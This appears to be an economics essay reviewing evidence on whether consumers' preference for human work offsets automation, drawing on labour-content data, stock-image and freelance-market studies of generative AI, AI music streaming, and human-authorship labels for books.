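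Richer American households buy more labour-intensive goods. In an earlier draft, Hubmer (2018) estimated the gap between households near the top and bottom of the income range at 6 to 8 percentage points. But the link almost disappears if goods are divided only into manufacturing and services, because the two have similar labour content. A general shift towards services therefore does little by itself to raise labour's share of income.

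Hubmer's supplement to the 2023 paper gives averages for 1982 to 2012:

| What households buy | Income elasticity | Share of the price that pays for work |
|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.97 | 66% |
| Restaurants and hotels | 1.68 | 71% |
| Education | 1.43 | 79% |
| Health care | 1.35 | 75% |
| Wholesale trade | 0.65 | 70% |
| Warehousing, couriers and post | 0.53 | 77% |
| Housing | 0.46 | 17% |

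Labour content measures how much human work a product needed with the machines of the time. Deliveries have a higher labour content than the arts, at 77 per cent, yet few people care whether a person drives the van. If driverless vans took over, that figure would fall sharply without any change in what customers wanted.

Housing also explains much of the difference in labour content between rich and poor households' spending. Most of the cost of housing goes to owners, and housing takes a larger share of poor households' budgets. Suppose one household spends half its budget on housing and half in restaurants, while a richer one spends a quarter on housing and the rest in restaurants. The labour content of their spending is 44 and 58 per cent respectively. A rough calculation from the sector averages suggests that housing accounts for over half of the link between income and labour content.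 Hubmer finds that the link remains when any one broad sector is left out, so housing doesn't explain all of it. Still, the link is a poor measure of how much the rich want human company.

Despite this pattern, labour's share of what Americans spend on consumption fell by 5.5 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. Shifts in spending towards labour-intensive goods raised it by 3.0 points, but a decline in the labour content of the goods themselves lowered it by 8.5. The shift in spending would have had to be almost three times as large to keep labour's share steady.

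Hubmer attributes the fall in labour content within goods mainly to cheaper equipment and software. As prices fell, firms bought so much more equipment and software that these took up a larger share of their costs. Labour content fell most in goods that relied heavily on equipment. Rising incomes roughly offset this effect until about 1980, when equipment prices began to fall about twice as fast. Trammell concludes that technology can outweigh a taste for labour-intensive goods.

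Investment differed from consumption. Its labour content fell by 13.1 points over the same three decades, and shifts in what firms bought did not slow the fall. This supports Patel's point that companies have no preference for human work that would offset the effect of cheaper machines.

Rising incomes still helped some workers despite the smaller labour share. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* estimates that rising incomes explain 42 per cent of the increase in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and 210 per cent of the increase for low-skilled workers. The second figure exceeds 100 per cent because other forces were pulling low-skilled workers' relative pay down. Rich households' demand for restaurant meals and care probably helped the people who provided them, whether or not the customers would have accepted a machine instead.

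### How large is the relational sector?

The answer depends on which jobs one counts. In the Forethought essay, Trammell uses arts, entertainment and recreation, which account for 1.1 per cent of American GDP, with wages under 0.6 per cent. Imas's broader list covers jobs held by nearly 50 million people, about three in ten American workers.

In Hubmer's figures, arts, entertainment and recreation averaged 1.1 per cent of consumer spending between 1982 and 2012. Adding education, health care, restaurants, hotels and other services such as hairdressing and repairs brings the total to 32 per cent. About three-quarters of that, or 24 per cent of consumer spending, paid for work somewhere in the supply chain.

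Neither definition measures how much human work customers would insist on. Even the narrow one includes casinos, where many customers play against machines. The broad one includes hospital billing clerks and restaurant dishwashers, whom customers never meet. If customers wanted people to do only a quarter of the work in the broad group, and machines did the rest, the human work would account for about 6 per cent of consumer spending at the old prices. That share could rise if human services became more expensive, as Imas expects.

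Household surveys also mix spending on human work with spending on goods. Imas notes that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio was larger for dining out, entertainment and education. But the survey's entertainment category includes televisions and pet food as well as concert tickets. Markets where buyers can get the same product from a person or a machine help show what they would pay for human work.

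### A marketplace that let AI in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large website that sells stock images for articles, advertisements and brochures. In December 2022 the website announced that it would accept AI-generated images, and it began doing so about six months later. Sellers had to label these images as AI-generated. The website continued to ban the use of AI in images of real brands because of copyright concerns.

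The ban gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They tracked about 1,450 search terms open to AI, such as "tennis ball", and 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. If sales rose by 10 per cent for brands and by 50 per cent for other terms, they would attribute the difference to AI, assuming that sales in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Sales in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change.

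Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, reports revised estimates:

| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Active sellers of images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The introduction to the 2025 paper and Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025) give smaller increases of 78 per cent for images and 39 per cent for sales. Those figures are the paper's logarithmic results read directly as percentages, which understates large increases, so the table converts the logarithmic results to actual percentage changes.

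Buyers had more images to choose from, and the images were better by Goldberg and Lam's measure, which uses sales from before AI arrived to predict how likely each new image is to sell. Images made without AI also improved slightly, probably because weaker sellers left, as Goldberg told Waikar.

The three measures of labour's value moved differently for human sellers. If every image sold before the change was human-made, the 2026 estimates imply that the human share of sales fell to about 40 per cent. The number of human sellers fell by 29 per cent and their total sales fell by about as much, so the average remaining seller sold roughly as many images as before. Human sellers' total output fell by only 15 per cent, so each remaining seller made about 20 per cent more images for the same sales. These are rough averages, and the sellers who left may have been the less active ones.

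The study can't show what happened to prices, because the website sets one price for all images. A customer might pay $30 a month for ten images, and the seller of each gets about $1. But equal prices make the study a useful test of whether buyers have even a weak preference for human work. Many buyers chose AI images even though they could see the AI label, filter those images out, and get a human-made image at no extra cost. Most buyers were businesses that needed an illustration, however, and someone choosing a painting for a bedroom might care more about who made it.

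Unusual requests did not protect human sellers either. Goldberg and Lam found that AI took over most completely in small markets for rarely requested subjects. These markets were the easiest for AI to enter because a photographer might have to travel or hire models to add an unusual subject, whereas an AI user only has to type a different description.

Production without AI fell less for pictures of people (about 17 per cent) than for other subjects (23 per cent). The website requires a signed release from anyone who appears in an image, and a release may be harder to obtain for an AI-generated face that resembles a real person. This protection for human sellers comes from the law and could disappear if the rules changed.

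*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators on a Japanese website for anime and manga art uploaded much less after the launch of a prominent image generator, while comic artists were less affected. A comic needs the same characters and style in panel after panel, which early generators struggled to produce. Comic artists would lose that advantage once AI could draw consistently. Illustrators of series that attracted many AI images, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads most, and illustrators more exposed to AI began to draw characters from a wider range of series.

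### Which freelance work kept its price

Freelancers usually work to a client's instructions, so they have more chances to deal with unusual requirements than sellers of finished stock images, but this did not protect all of them. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites Demirci and colleagues' finding that advertised jobs in writing and coding that AI could do fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual jobs. Jobs creating images fell by 17 per cent.

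*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues of around three million job advertisements from 2021 to 2023. Total demand for freelancers kept growing, but demand for writing and translation fell, especially for short jobs. In fields that AI complements, such as machine learning, experienced freelancers gained work while beginners lost it.

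Skill was less help to people whose own work AI could do. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* describes a study of Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, in which high earners had the steepest falls in work and pay. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) suggest a reason in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. They tested how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predicted clients' choices on Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, profiles became less important to the prediction in the fields most exposed to AI, and rates became more important. A translator who charges double because of 15 years' experience has a lot to lose if clients think any translator with an AI model is good enough.

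Faster work can lower the price of a job even if a freelancer still does it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of whom used AI. Because their clients knew the same tools, the time a job took with AI became the basis for its price. Suppose a logo used to take ten hours at $10 an hour and now takes two. If the client pays $20 instead of $100, the freelancer needs five times as many orders to earn the same income.

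Complex work seems to have kept its price better than simple work. 9am.works' *AI premium or AI discount* reports Upwork's figures for 2026, in which earnings from the most complex AI-assisted work rose by 45 per cent while simple AI work earned 28 per cent less than a year before. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* adds that contracts worth over $1,000 became more common on Upwork. Upwork makes money from freelancers' contracts, so it has an interest in reporting good news. Earnings also depend on the amount of work as well as its price.

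None of this is much evidence of a human premium. Clients seem to have paid people for complex work because AI could not yet do it alone. AI agents have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, so they may soon be able to do projects that they couldn't do when clients posted them.

### Music and books

Musicians face competition from a large volume of AI-generated music, but listeners had largely ignored it by late 2025. That November, the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, around a third of all new tracks. They accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of listening, and Deezer believed that up to 70 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, from software that plays tracks to collect royalties.

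This is weak evidence that listeners prefer human musicians, because most new songs by humans also attract few listeners and Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. A fairer comparison would give human and AI songs the same promotion. Musicians can also lose income without losing listeners if shops and video makers replace licensed background music with AI tracks.

Books are harder to study because readers often can't tell which ones AI wrote. In 2023 Amazon began requiring self-publishing authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, but it did not share this information with readers. It also limited each author to three new titles a day, which suggests how easy it had become to produce a book. Without a public label, researchers can't easily compare the sales of human and AI books, and readers who want a human author don't know which book to buy.

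### Labels for human work

Makridis argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) that if audiences value human-made work, trustworthy evidence of who made it becomes economically important. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark in 2025. Authors declare that a person wrote the book, though they may use AI for minor help such as checking spelling. The Guild keeps a public register and can act against misuse of the mark, but it relies mainly on authors' honesty. A British scheme, Books by People, instead certifies publishers by reviewing their procedures and testing samples of their books.

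Even if nobody lies, a single "human-made" label can't show readers how an author used AI. The author might have asked AI for a plot and then written every sentence, or written a draft and let AI polish it. Readers may disagree about whether either book is human-made.

Checking the text doesn't reliably show whether a person wrote a book. Suppose 900 human-written books and 100 AI-written ones apply for a "human-written" label, and a detection program catches 90 per cent of the AI books but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the human ones. Ten AI books would get the label, and 18 human-written books would be refused it. Checking drafts and notes would help, but it takes time, and AI can produce convincing drafts too.

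The stock image website was well placed to enforce honest disclosure of AI use. Its staff and software screened every image, and it could remove all of a seller's work if the seller lied about using AI. Goldberg and Lam add that sellers had little to gain from lying because all images cost the same. A successful human label would increase the reward for lying. An author who could use the label to charge £2 more for each of 10,000 copies would gain £20,000 from a false declaration.

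There is still no good sales evidence that buyers pay more for products labelled as human-made. Comparing certified books with others would not show whether the label makes buyers pay more, because authors who apply for one may already have more loyal readers. A publisher could run a better test by labelling the same book in some shops but not in others, and varying the price.
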